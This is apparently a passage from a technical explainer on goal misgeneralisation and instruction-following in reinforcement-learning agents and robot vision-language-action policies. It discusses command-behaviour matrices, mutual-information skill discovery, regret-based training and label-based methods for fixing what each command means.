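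*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) notes that behaviour caused by a badly specified reward scores highly on that reward, while a misgeneralising agent scores poorly. An engineer can therefore tell them apart by scoring the failed episodes with the training objective. The shifting robot's mistakes score the maximum of 2 bits, so the objective is at fault. If a robot earns 1 for ending in the right room and 0 otherwise, driving to the wrong room scores 0, so the objective is not to blame.

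This check needs an objective that software can compute in any situation. A robot that learned by copying demonstrations doesn't have one, so in a scene without demonstrations, someone has to decide what a demonstrator would have done.

A low score can also mean that the agent is incompetent. Langosco and colleagues separate the two cases by comparing how likely the agent's path would be if it were seeking a goal and if it had no goal. In a small grid, the probability that the path came from a goal-seeker was 99.99 per cent for a path to the goal's old position and 7 per cent for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, where it is easier to record what the agent went for.

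### Changing only the command

Suppose each of the four rooms holds a coloured box (red in A, blue in B, green in C and yellow in D) and each command names a box. The engineer can test the robot as follows.

1. Before any test, write down which outcomes fulfil each command.
2. Choose a familiar scene in which the robot could carry out every command, and start every episode from the same state.
3. Run each command many times and change nothing else. Record which box the robot goes to, with an extra column for "none". Record separately whether it completes the task.
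4. Move the boxes and repeat.
5. Apply the training objective to the episodes that failed.

The extra column distinguishes a robot that gets stuck in the corridor from one that drives to the wrong box. The number of runs also matters, because a command that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). After 100 failures in a row, the limit is 3 per cent.

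The results form a command-behaviour matrix for each scene. The last column below gives the mutual information between command and box within one scene.

| Pattern in the matrix | Likely fault | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| One high entry per row, off the diagonal | Swapped names | 2 bits |
| Two rows alike, the others distinct | Merged goals | 1.5 bits |
| All rows alike | Command ignored | 0 bits |
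| High diagonal in familiar scenes only | Misgeneralisation | 2 bits in familiar scenes, 0 to 2 in new ones |

A mutual information score would show that a robot ignores its commands or merges two of them, although a score of 1.5 bits wouldn't identify which two. It would not detect swapped names. In the matrix, two rows may be alike because two commands mean the same thing, and swapped names may come from a faulty relabelling model instead of a mutual information objective. Only the training records can show what caused the swap.

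### The same score after the boxes move

The score is hardest to interpret for misgeneralisation. Suppose the robot has learned that "red" means room A, and someone moves every box one room along. When told "red box", the robot drives to room A and finds the yellow box. It gets all four commands wrong, but each command still leads to a different box, so the mutual information is still 2 bits.

In this scene alone, the matrix looks just like one for swapped names. The matrix from the familiar scene distinguishes the two cases, because its diagonal was high. The engineer can also redraw both matrices with rooms as columns. For this robot, the redrawn matrices match, because each command sends it to the same room wherever the boxes are.

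She could instead pool the episodes from many scenes before calculating the score. The table assumes that all 24 arrangements of the boxes are equally common.

| Robot | One scene, by box | All scenes, by box | All scenes, by room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Returns to each box's training room | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Swaps the names of the boxes | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
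| Always drives to room A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The engineer can identify the robot that returns to the training rooms from the pooled score by box, but has to know that boxes matter, because this robot would score higher than the obedient one on the pooled score by room. No column distinguishes the obedient robot from the one that swaps names.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The original experiments on goal misgeneralisation trained agents with an ordinary reward rather than a mutual-information objective. The agents had no goal input, so there were no commands to swap. They have only one symptom in common with mismatched agents trained on mutual information, which is skilful behaviour aimed at the wrong thing.

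Langosco and colleagues adapted simple video games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced this problem.

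The agent could have learned "go right" or "go to the end wall". To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall. The part of the system that predicts future reward had learned something different. It predicted the most reward just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to its predictions in 950 images.

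In a maze game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese moved, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the goal was to reach yellow things or lines, and the training reward fit both.

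A fourth game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extended the idea beyond games with a fixed reward. In one case, the language model Gopher received a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown numbers. In these examples, the model asked the user for the unknown values before answering. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question, such as what 6 was. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask before answering".

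### When revealing cases are rare

In CoinRun, a few levels with the coin elsewhere were enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share may not be enough. Suppose a mouse can score at most 1 in any maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average score, it may produce this mouse.

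One remedy is to concentrate training on the mazes where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between its score and the best achievable score in that maze. A mouse that seeks the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but up to 1 point of regret when it isn't, so it soon trains mostly on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. A theorem guarantees that if training brings the worst-case regret within 0.01 of its minimum, the agent's average score is within 0.01 of the best achievable for any mix of mazes.

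Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid games, varying the share of revealing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With ordinary training on random levels, agents misgeneralised until the share reached about 10 per cent in two of the games and about 1 per cent in the third. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent in the game with cheese in the corner. The strongest of them, which also edits levels and uses the exact best score for each, succeeded in every game at every share above zero.

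Outside a simple game, software usually has to estimate the best score. When the level-editing method used such an estimate in the game with keys and chests, it performed worse than ordinary training. It also could not help when the share of revealing levels was zero, unless its edits could create some.

The method needs a reward that is correct in the rare cases, so it cannot fix a specification failure. For example, the shifting robot has no regret when regret is measured by mutual information.

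*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that agents that propose their own targets while planning can misgeneralise less if a model evaluates each target and rejects unsuitable ones. This might stop a planner from pursuing a target left over from training, but it wouldn't correct a policy that maps a user's command to the wrong behaviour.

### Robots that follow the scene

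Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually learn by copying demonstrations, without a mutual information objective. Many researchers test them on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks.

A policy can score high on such tasks without following instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The arm moved almost exactly as before when the instruction was replaced with a meaningless string such as "xxx". When the bottle was missing, the arm closed on the air where the bottle usually stood.

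Nonsense instructions have no correct response, so a better test is to give the robot a different instruction that it could carry out. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another visible object within reach. They tested four policies, two of which (FastWAM and LingBot-VA) also learn to predict future images. They used ten simulated scenes with six objects each, and six real scenes. The table shows which object the arm made a committed move towards.

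| Policy | Setting | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

In a matrix with one row per command, the six rows for a scene would be nearly alike. This failure would show up as low mutual information between command and outcome, where the maximum for six equally likely commands is 2.58 bits. If we assume that the arm always obeys the original command and that every miss on the other five goes to the original object, π0.5 scores about 0.28 bits in simulation and GR00T N1.7 about 0.03.

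The instruction did still affect the policies' behaviour, however. On the same set of tasks, replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent. Jiang and colleagues could also recover the name of the requested object from the policies' internal signals with high accuracy. So a drop in success after the instruction is scrambled shows that the words affect the robot, but not that they determine which object it goes to. Finding the right name inside the network doesn't show that the arm will go to that object either.

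Counting only completed tasks doesn't separate choosing the wrong object from dropping the right one, so *APT* (2026) scores the choice of object separately from physical success. In the generalisation test where the two policies differed most, its own policy followed the instruction 82 per cent of the time and π0.5 62 per cent. *LA4VLA* (2026) instead keeps an instruction such as "lower the object downward toward the target" and removes or replaces the picture. If the direction of movement then changes, the policy was probably relying on the picture to choose that direction.

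### Why demonstrations can make instructions redundant

Robot demonstrations often pair each scene with one task. If a cabinet appears only in demonstrations of opening it, a policy can copy them perfectly without reading the instruction. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on mutual information. With ℓ for the instruction, a for the action and v for the image,

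I(ℓ;a|v) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|a,v) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

Once the image is known, the action can't provide more information about the instruction than the uncertainty that remains about it. If 99 per cent of the demonstrations in a scene have one instruction and 1 per cent have another, that uncertainty is 0.08 bits. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) uses this inequality to show that the best policy without instructions has only a slightly larger training loss than the best policy with them. In this example, the difference is at most 0.08 bits per demonstration.

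Lian and colleagues tested the effect by training a policy with and without instructions on LIBERO's four sets of tasks.

| Task set | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three sets, each scene has one task. In the Goal set, ten tasks share the same arrangement of objects, so 9.8 per cent is about what a policy would achieve by doing the same one every time. The 97.4 per cent result shows that the same kind of policy can learn to use instructions when the demonstrations require it.

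This differs from the problem with DIAYN, which makes behaviour depend on the code but doesn't determine what the code means. Robot demonstrations show the right behaviour for each instruction, but the policy may be able to copy them without using the instruction at all. This is best described as misgeneralisation, because the policy copies its training data correctly but fails when a familiar scene comes with a new request. Someone who counts the choice of demonstrations as part of the specification could reasonably call it a specification failure.

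### Following the words to the wrong place

Some policies use the instruction to choose a place and still miss the object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished these policies from ones that ignore the instruction. They tested six vision-language-action models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed.

One test swapped the requested object with another and left the instruction unchanged. Five policies closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old place, where the other object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. This result alone doesn't show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old place, because both pointed there.

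In the other test, the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object. Three policies went to the location for the scene's usual task. The other three, all from the π family, mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scene. Zhang and colleagues call these behaviours the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut. A mutual information score would be near zero for the scene shortcut but could be high for the instruction shortcut, as for the robot that returns to each box's training room.

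Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 mostly went for the scene's original object, which seems to conflict with this. If the requested object's place in training was the same as the original object's position, both shortcuts would send the arm there. Differences in how the two groups trained and tested π0.5 could also explain the conflict. Testing π0.5 in scenes where the two places are far apart would settle the question.

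Zhang and colleagues then examined two routes by which the instruction can affect movement in π0.5. On the grounding route, the instruction helps the network locate the named object in the image, and the movement depends on that location. On the direct route, the instruction affects the movement without passing through the image. They blocked each route separately in 200 episodes with a moved object. Under a stricter count, the unaltered policy reached the object 29 times, compared with 0 times when the grounding route was blocked and 64 when the direct route was blocked. With the objects in their usual places, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded with the direct route blocked, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the conflict.

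Amplifying the effect of language can therefore make a policy's errors worse. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) compares a policy's movement with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference. On the paper's own test of alternative instructions in familiar scenes, this improved π0.5's language grounding by 9.7 per cent and its task success by 3.6 per cent. But suppose an object has moved, and the grounding route pulls the arm 1 unit towards it while the direct route pulls the arm 3 units towards the object's old place. The instruction's total effect is then 2 units in the wrong direction, and doubling that effect increases the error to 4 units.

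Zhang and colleagues adjust the routes separately. Let v be the movement signal that the network calculates, v_g the change due to the grounding route and v_d the change due to the direct route. Their method uses

v + a v_g − v_d

with a positive number a. In the example, with a = 1, the result is −2 + 1 + 3 = 2 units towards the object. Without any retraining, this raised the rate at which π0.5 reached moved objects from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent, and task success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. The method relies on the network having learned to locate the object. Blocking either route in the older π0 produced no reaches to the moved object, so there was apparently little to amplify.

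### Adding an information term

LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, is an exception among these robot policies because its training includes a mutual information term:

log π(a|v,ℓ) − log p(a|v) = log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v)

The left side compares the probability of an action with and without the instruction. The right side has the same form as DIAYN's reward, log q(z|s) − log p(z), except that the instruction replaces the code z and every term is conditional on the image.

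The permutation argument also applies to LangForce's information term. Suppose a scene contains a bowl, a drawer and a stove. A policy that puts the bowl on the stove when told "drawer", and in the drawer when told "stove", has as much mutual information between instruction and action as one that obeys. LangForce also keeps the losses for copying demonstrations, which penalise the swap. Their weights add up to 1, and the information term has a weight of 0.1.

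Lian and colleagues compared LangForce with a similar policy that lacked the new parts.

| Test | Without LangForce | With LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, four simulated tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa, 24 simulated tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Real vegetables, 120 trials | 59.2% | 80.8% |
| Real block of an unseen colour, 30 trials | 6.7% | 30.0% |

The gains are substantial, but success rates don't show how many failures were wrong choices and how many were fumbled grasps. A command-behaviour matrix for the vegetables would separate the two.

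The information term also may not work entirely as the formula suggests. In the software, the term uses internal signals that have received only the image. These signals can't contain any information about the instruction beyond what the image provides, so the term doesn't directly measure how much the action depends on the instruction. Lian and colleagues report that LangForce preserves the underlying model's ability to converse, which ordinary robot training damaged, so better use of language in general could account for part of the improvement.

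The inequality I(ℓ;a|v) ≤ H(ℓ|v) also limits how much adding an information term can help. If every training scene has exactly one instruction, H(ℓ|v) is zero, so no objective can raise I(ℓ;a|v) above zero on those data. An information term can strengthen a link between words and actions that the demonstrations contain, but it cannot supply the correct action for a command that they never show.

Lian and colleagues themselves say the fundamental long-term solution is to collect ambiguous scenes, where several tasks are possible. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind, with many instructions for the same arrangement of objects. Additional training data raised success from 0 to 90 per cent when the policy trained on a single task, but success reached only 28 per cent when it trained on many tasks together.

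## How much supervision does it take to fix what each code means?

If the robot's four codes lead to four different rooms, the engineer needs only log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits to identify the right one of the 24 possible matchings of codes to rooms. The first code she runs could lead to any of the four rooms, so seeing where the robot stops gives her 2 bits. The second run gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and the third gives 1 bit and leaves only one room for the fourth code.

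In general, matching n distinct skills to n known meanings takes n − 1 labelled pairs, each made up of a code and the behaviour it produces. Together these pairs carry log₂(n!) bits, where n! is the number of possible matchings.

| Skills | Labelled pairs needed | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4.6 bits |
| 20 | 19 | 61 bits |
| 50 | 49 | 214 bits |
| 100 | 99 | 525 bits |

Even 525 bits is only about 66 characters of plain text.

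These counts assume that every skill on the list exists. The sharing robot breaks this assumption because it goes to room C under both code 3 and code 4. After three runs that end in rooms A, B and C, the engineer would wrongly conclude by elimination that code 4 leads to room D.

The counts are also right only if each code does the same thing every time. If each skill ends in its usual room nine times in ten, the chance that one run of each code shows the usual room every time is 73 per cent for three codes. For 49 codes it is 0.6 per cent, so she would have to repeat the runs. The policy must also stay as it is, because further training can make any list out of date.

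### Labels for continuous codes

There are infinitely many continuous codes, but a few labels can still be enough if the engineer knows how codes relate to behaviour. Suppose each code is a list of d numbers, and she knows that the robot's movement is a rotated or mirrored copy of its code. She runs d codes and writes them as the columns of a matrix Z, with the resulting movements as the columns of X. The unknown rotation or reflection Q satisfies QZ = X, so

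Q = XZ⁻¹

The inverse exists if the codes are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

With compass directions, d is 2. If the engineer sends the code for north and the robot drives east, the robot may be rotating every direction 90 degrees clockwise, or it may be swapping north and east. To find out which, she sends the code for east. The robot will drive south if it is rotating directions and north if it is swapping them.

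The same formula works for any other linear map, such as one that stretches or slants the directions, but the choice of test codes then matters more. If two test codes are only 5 degrees apart, an error in measuring the movement for one of them can grow elevenfold in the prediction for a code at right angles to the other.

No finite number of labels is enough if the map can be any smooth distortion. Suppose the codes fill a disc and the engineer tests codes at several distances from the centre. The robot could obey at exactly those distances and rotate the codes in between by an angle that changes smoothly with distance. The mutual information would be the same as if it always obeyed.

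She can rule this out only if she knows how quickly behaviour can change between neighbouring codes and tests codes close enough together. With ten test values per dimension, a two-dimensional code needs 100 tests and a 16-dimensional code needs 10¹⁶. If she knows the map is linear, 16 well-chosen tests are enough for the 16-dimensional code.

### When an agent's features match the true state

*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which such a linear relationship holds. The proof covers contrastive successor features (CSF), the method that scores how well a step matches a code by multiplying the two vectors. It doesn't cover DIAYN.

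The agent receives an observation o, such as a camera image, which depends on a hidden true state s. Its encoder φ turns the observation into a list of features. A guarantee that the features recover the true state, up to some simple transformation, is called an identifiability result. This one makes the following assumptions:

- Each step changes the state by a vector s′ − s of length 1, and over all codes these changes point in every direction equally often.
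- Under code z, the changes cluster around the direction z, with probability proportional to exp(κ zᵀ(s′ − s)). The number κ sets how tightly they cluster.
- An ideal observer can infer the code from the change of state.
- The codes point in enough different directions to span the space.
- Different states give different observations, and the observation varies continuously with the state.
- Training finds the best possible encoder for the contrastive objective.

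The theorem then says that

φ(o′) − φ(o) = A(s′ − s)

where A is an unknown matrix that is the same for every step. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that the features themselves are also a linear function of the state. So the features may rotate, stretch or mix the true coordinates, and d linearly independent pairs of feature changes and true changes would determine A.

The second assumption matters most for obedience. Suppose the state is the robot's position, measured east and north, and the robot always drives 90 degrees clockwise of its code. The assumption is false in these coordinates but true if we turn the axes by 90 degrees, and the theorem then applies to the turned axes. If the engineer makes the assumption in her own coordinates, she has already assumed that the code for north sends the robot north.

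The evidence for the assumptions about directions is also indirect. Reizinger and colleagues point out that CSF's learned features show the expected patterns, but the assumptions are about the true state.

Experiments on a simulated half-cheetah, an ant and a quadruped tested the result by fitting the best linear map between the features and the simulator's true state. The fit was strong when the agent observed the state directly, although an encoder could achieve this by copying its input. When the quadruped learned from images, the fit was still good for the features but only moderate for changes in the features.

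The fit uses the simulator's true states as labels. Rotating all the codes and features together would leave the fit just as good, because the fitted map would adjust to compensate. The fit can therefore be perfect even if the ant walks in the wrong direction on every command.

Training with a small fixed set of codes worsened the fit and reduced the area the ant explored. Using fewer features than the state has dimensions also worsened the fit, but the best of the sampled skills still did well on tasks. An agent can evidently have useful skills even if its full state can't be recovered from its features.

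### Good and bad places

Other methods add information during training to make the skills more useful. This information ties a code to a behaviour only if shuffling the codes in both the policy and the discriminator changes the average reward.

Choosing what the discriminator observes doesn't fix what each code means. If DIAYN's discriminator receives only the ant's centre of mass, any code can still lead to any position, and the controller in the waypoint test learned which codes to use.

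Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, use a small number of labels to keep an agent away from undesirable places. Their method builds on METRA, which rewards the agent for moving far in the direction of its code. A labeller marks short segments of behaviour, usually 20 steps long, as bad, neutral or good. For each state, the software finds the distance in φ to the nearest labelled state of each kind, and turns the three distances into a weight w between 0 and 2. The reward is

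w(s)(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

If the nearest good state is 0 units away, the nearest neutral one 2 and the nearest bad one 3, the weight is 1.80. Swapping the distances to the good and bad states lowers the weight to 0.20, so the same step earns a ninth as much reward.

In most tests, a program with fixed rules supplied 40 labels. The table shows the results for the ant. The agent's skills score +1 for each safe square of ground they visit and −1 for each unsafe one. For the last column, the researchers set the weights by hand.

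| Task | METRA | COLLIE | Handwritten weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the north | −1,426 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Stay within a set range | −1,247 | 362 | 621 |
| Avoid hazardous areas | 1,179 | 1,149 | 1,296 |

With 40 labels, COLLIE did much better than METRA in the first two tasks, where METRA often went into unsafe areas. In the third, METRA did about as well without labels. With only 10 labels, COLLIE's score in the north task fell to 801 and varied widely between runs.

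These labels can teach the ant to avoid the south, but they don't determine which code sends it in a given direction, such as north-east. Rotating φ and the codes together changes neither METRA's reward nor the weight, which depends only on distances in φ.

Luan and colleagues measure safe coverage and performance on later tasks, not whether a given code produces a behaviour chosen in advance. One comparison shows how much a user could gain by testing the skills before choosing one. On a task that penalised the ant for leaving the north, METRA's skills had an average return of −1,897, but its best skill scored 1,249. COLLIE's average was 1,054 and its best was 1,460. Guidance helps most when a user picks a code without testing it, because far fewer of the skills are bad.

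### Descriptions and games

Language can also make skills more meaningful without naming them. Rho and colleagues describe an earlier method, Language Guided Skill Discovery, in which a language model describes the states and training favours skills whose descriptions differ. That requirement alone would leave the codes interchangeable, since swapping the codes of two skills doesn't change how much their descriptions differ. Rho and colleagues add that describing all the states an agent explores becomes impractical as its body becomes more complex.

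Rho and colleagues use competitive games to guide skill learning, and the game reward doesn't tie skills to particular codes either. To measure how varied the skills were, they recorded a five-second clip of each one and had a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describe it. Another model turned the descriptions into vectors, and the score was the average distance between pairs of vectors. If the vision-language model labeled a clip meaningless, every pair that included it got a distance of zero.

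The game-trained skills scored about twice as high as the best alternative on a simulated ant and a humanoid, and 28 per cent higher on a robot arm. The prompt for the arm was about which part of the table it moved over, so the score there mainly measured variety in position. The score is an average over all pairs of skills, so shuffling which code goes with which skill would not change it.

The descriptions used to measure variety could also show what each code does. The humanoid has six skills, so six correct descriptions would make a complete dictionary, which requires only log₂ 720 ≈ 9.5 bits. If an engineer had named each code before training, comparing those names with the descriptions would measure whether each command produces the behaviour it names, which the variety score doesn't measure.

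But one description per code may not be enough, because a skill's effect can depend on what the robot was doing before. The boxing humanoid leans back to avoid a punch when it switches from skill 5 to skill 2, but throws a strong forward punch when it switches from skill 2 to skill 5. Six skills allow 30 such switches, so a full dictionary might need 36 entries, six for the skills and 30 for the switches.

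Rho and colleagues reduce this problem by hiding the opponent from both the low-level policy and the discriminator, so a skill can't depend directly on where the opponent is. They suggest people can cope if each skill has a predictable meaning in each of a few situations.

The paper's appendix examines five methods that use mutual information to attach behaviours to codes, and identifies what guides the choice of behaviours in each. In DIAYN, the guidance is little more than random exploration. In SDAX, a method for agile walking robots, it comes from rewards for tasks such as climbing and leaping. Only RGSD uses the guidance to fix which code each behaviour gets before the agent starts to practise.

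### Recorded motions that set the codes

*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* introduces RGSD, which starts with 20 recordings of human movement, such as walking backwards or throwing a punch. Each lasts between 2 and 5 seconds. Training then has three steps:

1. An encoder, μ, learns to turn short sequences of poses into directions in a 16-dimensional space. Poses from the same recording should point in the same direction and those from different recordings in different directions.
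2. The average direction for recording m becomes its code, z_m. The software keeps a frozen copy of the encoder.
3. The policy runs under code z_m and earns a reward of κ μ(s)ᵀz_m plus a constant in each state s.

This is DIAYN's reward, but with a discriminator that no longer adapts to the policy. Suppose the codes for walking and punching are at right angles. Under the walking code, μ(s)ᵀz_m is 1 if the robot walks and 0 if it punches, so swapping the two skills lowers the reward.

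The reward alone doesn't make the robot perform the whole movement, because every pose in a recording has the same direction. It helps that the encoder also receives the last five poses and a number that tracks progress through the movement, and that a training episode ends if the body strays too far from the recording.

RGSD builds on DIAYN because METRA has trouble with repeated movements. After a full walking cycle, the body is back in its starting pose. If the state describes only the pose, the total displacement in φ is zero, and so is METRA's total reward.

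ASE, a method from 2022, also learns from recorded motion. It combines mutual information with a reward for movement that a learned model can't distinguish from the recordings. This makes the movement look human, but no recording has a code of its own. For each recording, the RGSD paper tried 500 ASE codes and kept the one that produced the closest movement. The average error in body-part position ranged from 8.2 centimetres for walking to 16.4 for running.

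To reproduce a recorded movement with RGSD, one can simply use that recording's code. The RGSD evaluation ran each code 500 times on a simulated humanoid and compared the resulting movement with the recording. This is close to measuring the diagonal of the command-behaviour matrix, with a distance instead of a success rate. RGSD followed the recordings more closely than Meta-Motivo, another imitation method, for four of five kinds of movement. Meta-Motivo scored better on naturalness, also for four of the five.

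*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* also tests whether the humanoid keeps to a commanded style while doing another task. A second policy chose codes to steer the humanoid to random points in a 20-metre square while it either sidestepped or moved backwards. RGSD kept to the style, even taking a long detour to move backwards towards a goal in front of it. Meta-Motivo moved backwards if the goal was behind the humanoid but walked forwards if it was in front. CALM, a variant of ASE in which each recording does have a code, ended up running forwards whichever style was commanded.

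In this test, the second policy earned its style reward for choosing a code close to the commanded style's code, regardless of how the robot then moved. The robot could therefore move in the wrong style and still collect the reward if the code didn't produce the intended movement. CALM's second policy may have chosen other codes, or its code for moving backwards may have failed in unfamiliar situations. A record of the chosen codes would show which happened. The researchers measured the resulting movement separately, and RGSD's was closer to the commanded styles than the other methods' was.

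The recordings fix the meaning of only 20 codes. For codes in between, RGSD trains a second encoder that can change with the policy, though training pulls it towards the frozen one. Nearby codes usually produce variations on the recorded movement, such as punches at other targets, but nobody has specified which code produces which variation. The 20 recordings supply much more information than the 61 bits needed to match 20 skills to 20 names, because they show the robot how to perform each movement.

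### Teaching an agent what "running" means

Hussonnois and colleagues reserve part of the code for a named category. For the simulated robots, the code has 32 numbers, and the last four indicate one of four categories, such as running or backflipping. A labeller watches segments of 25 steps and either names the category or marks the segment as irrelevant. A predictor learns from these labels, and the agent earns more reward when the predictor recognises the category in the agent's code.

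The agent loses reward if it swaps running and backflipping, because the predictor learned the categories from the labels rather than from the agent's codes. The labels therefore tie each category to its part of the code, but they don't determine what the other 28 numbers do, so a user can ask for running but may not know which codes make the robot run slowly.

Matching four existing skills to four names takes three labels, but the main experiments used 1,400 simulated ones. More are needed because the skills don't exist yet at the start of training, and the predictor needs examples to learn what each category looks like. Many segments also show nothing relevant. When the software picked segments at random, only 2 per cent of the hopper's labels named one of the four categories, which would be 28 of 1,400. Hussonnois and colleagues use the predictor to choose more promising segments, which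 raised the share above 50 per cent for every robot.

The type of feedback also affects how many labels are useful. Another common approach is to show a person two segments and ask which is better. Hussonnois and colleagues calculate how often each kind of question gives information about a relevant category, assuming that half of all segments are irrelevant and the rest are evenly divided among the categories.

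| Relevant categories | Useful when naming one segment | Useful when comparing two segments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 11% |
| 16 | 50% | 3% |

The calculation for comparisons assumes that each question is about one chosen category, so a pair is useful only if exactly one of its segments belongs to that category.

In one experiment, a point had to learn to travel to between 2 and 16 named sectors of a circular room. After training, the researchers sampled 1,000 skills and checked how well the skills for each category covered its sector. This comes close to testing whether commands work, but the researchers report overall precision (the share of skills that are relevant) and recall, and it is unclear whether a skill that goes to the wrong named sector counts as a mistake. A full table showing which behaviour followed each command would settle this. The skills learned from comparisons became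 much worse at covering the sectors once there were four or more, while those learned from named segments covered them more consistently.

The researchers tested randomly chosen skills on simulated robots without further training, drawing their own method's skills only from the named categories. Even with 40 labels, their method did better than ComSD, which uses no human feedback. The test shows that the labels made the available skills more useful, but it doesn't separately measure whether the code for running makes the robot run.

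In a smaller trial, some of the researchers gave 400 labels for four sectors in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked much like those from simulated labels, even though the human and simulated labels differed 30 per cent of the time. They differed partly because people often accepted paths that ended close to a sector, while the simulator rejected them.

In other tests, getting 10 per cent of the labels wrong did little harm, but getting more than 50 per cent wrong greatly reduced performance without further training. The mistakes in those tests were random, and random mistakes can partly cancel out as labels accumulate, unlike consistent ones such as always calling backflips "running".
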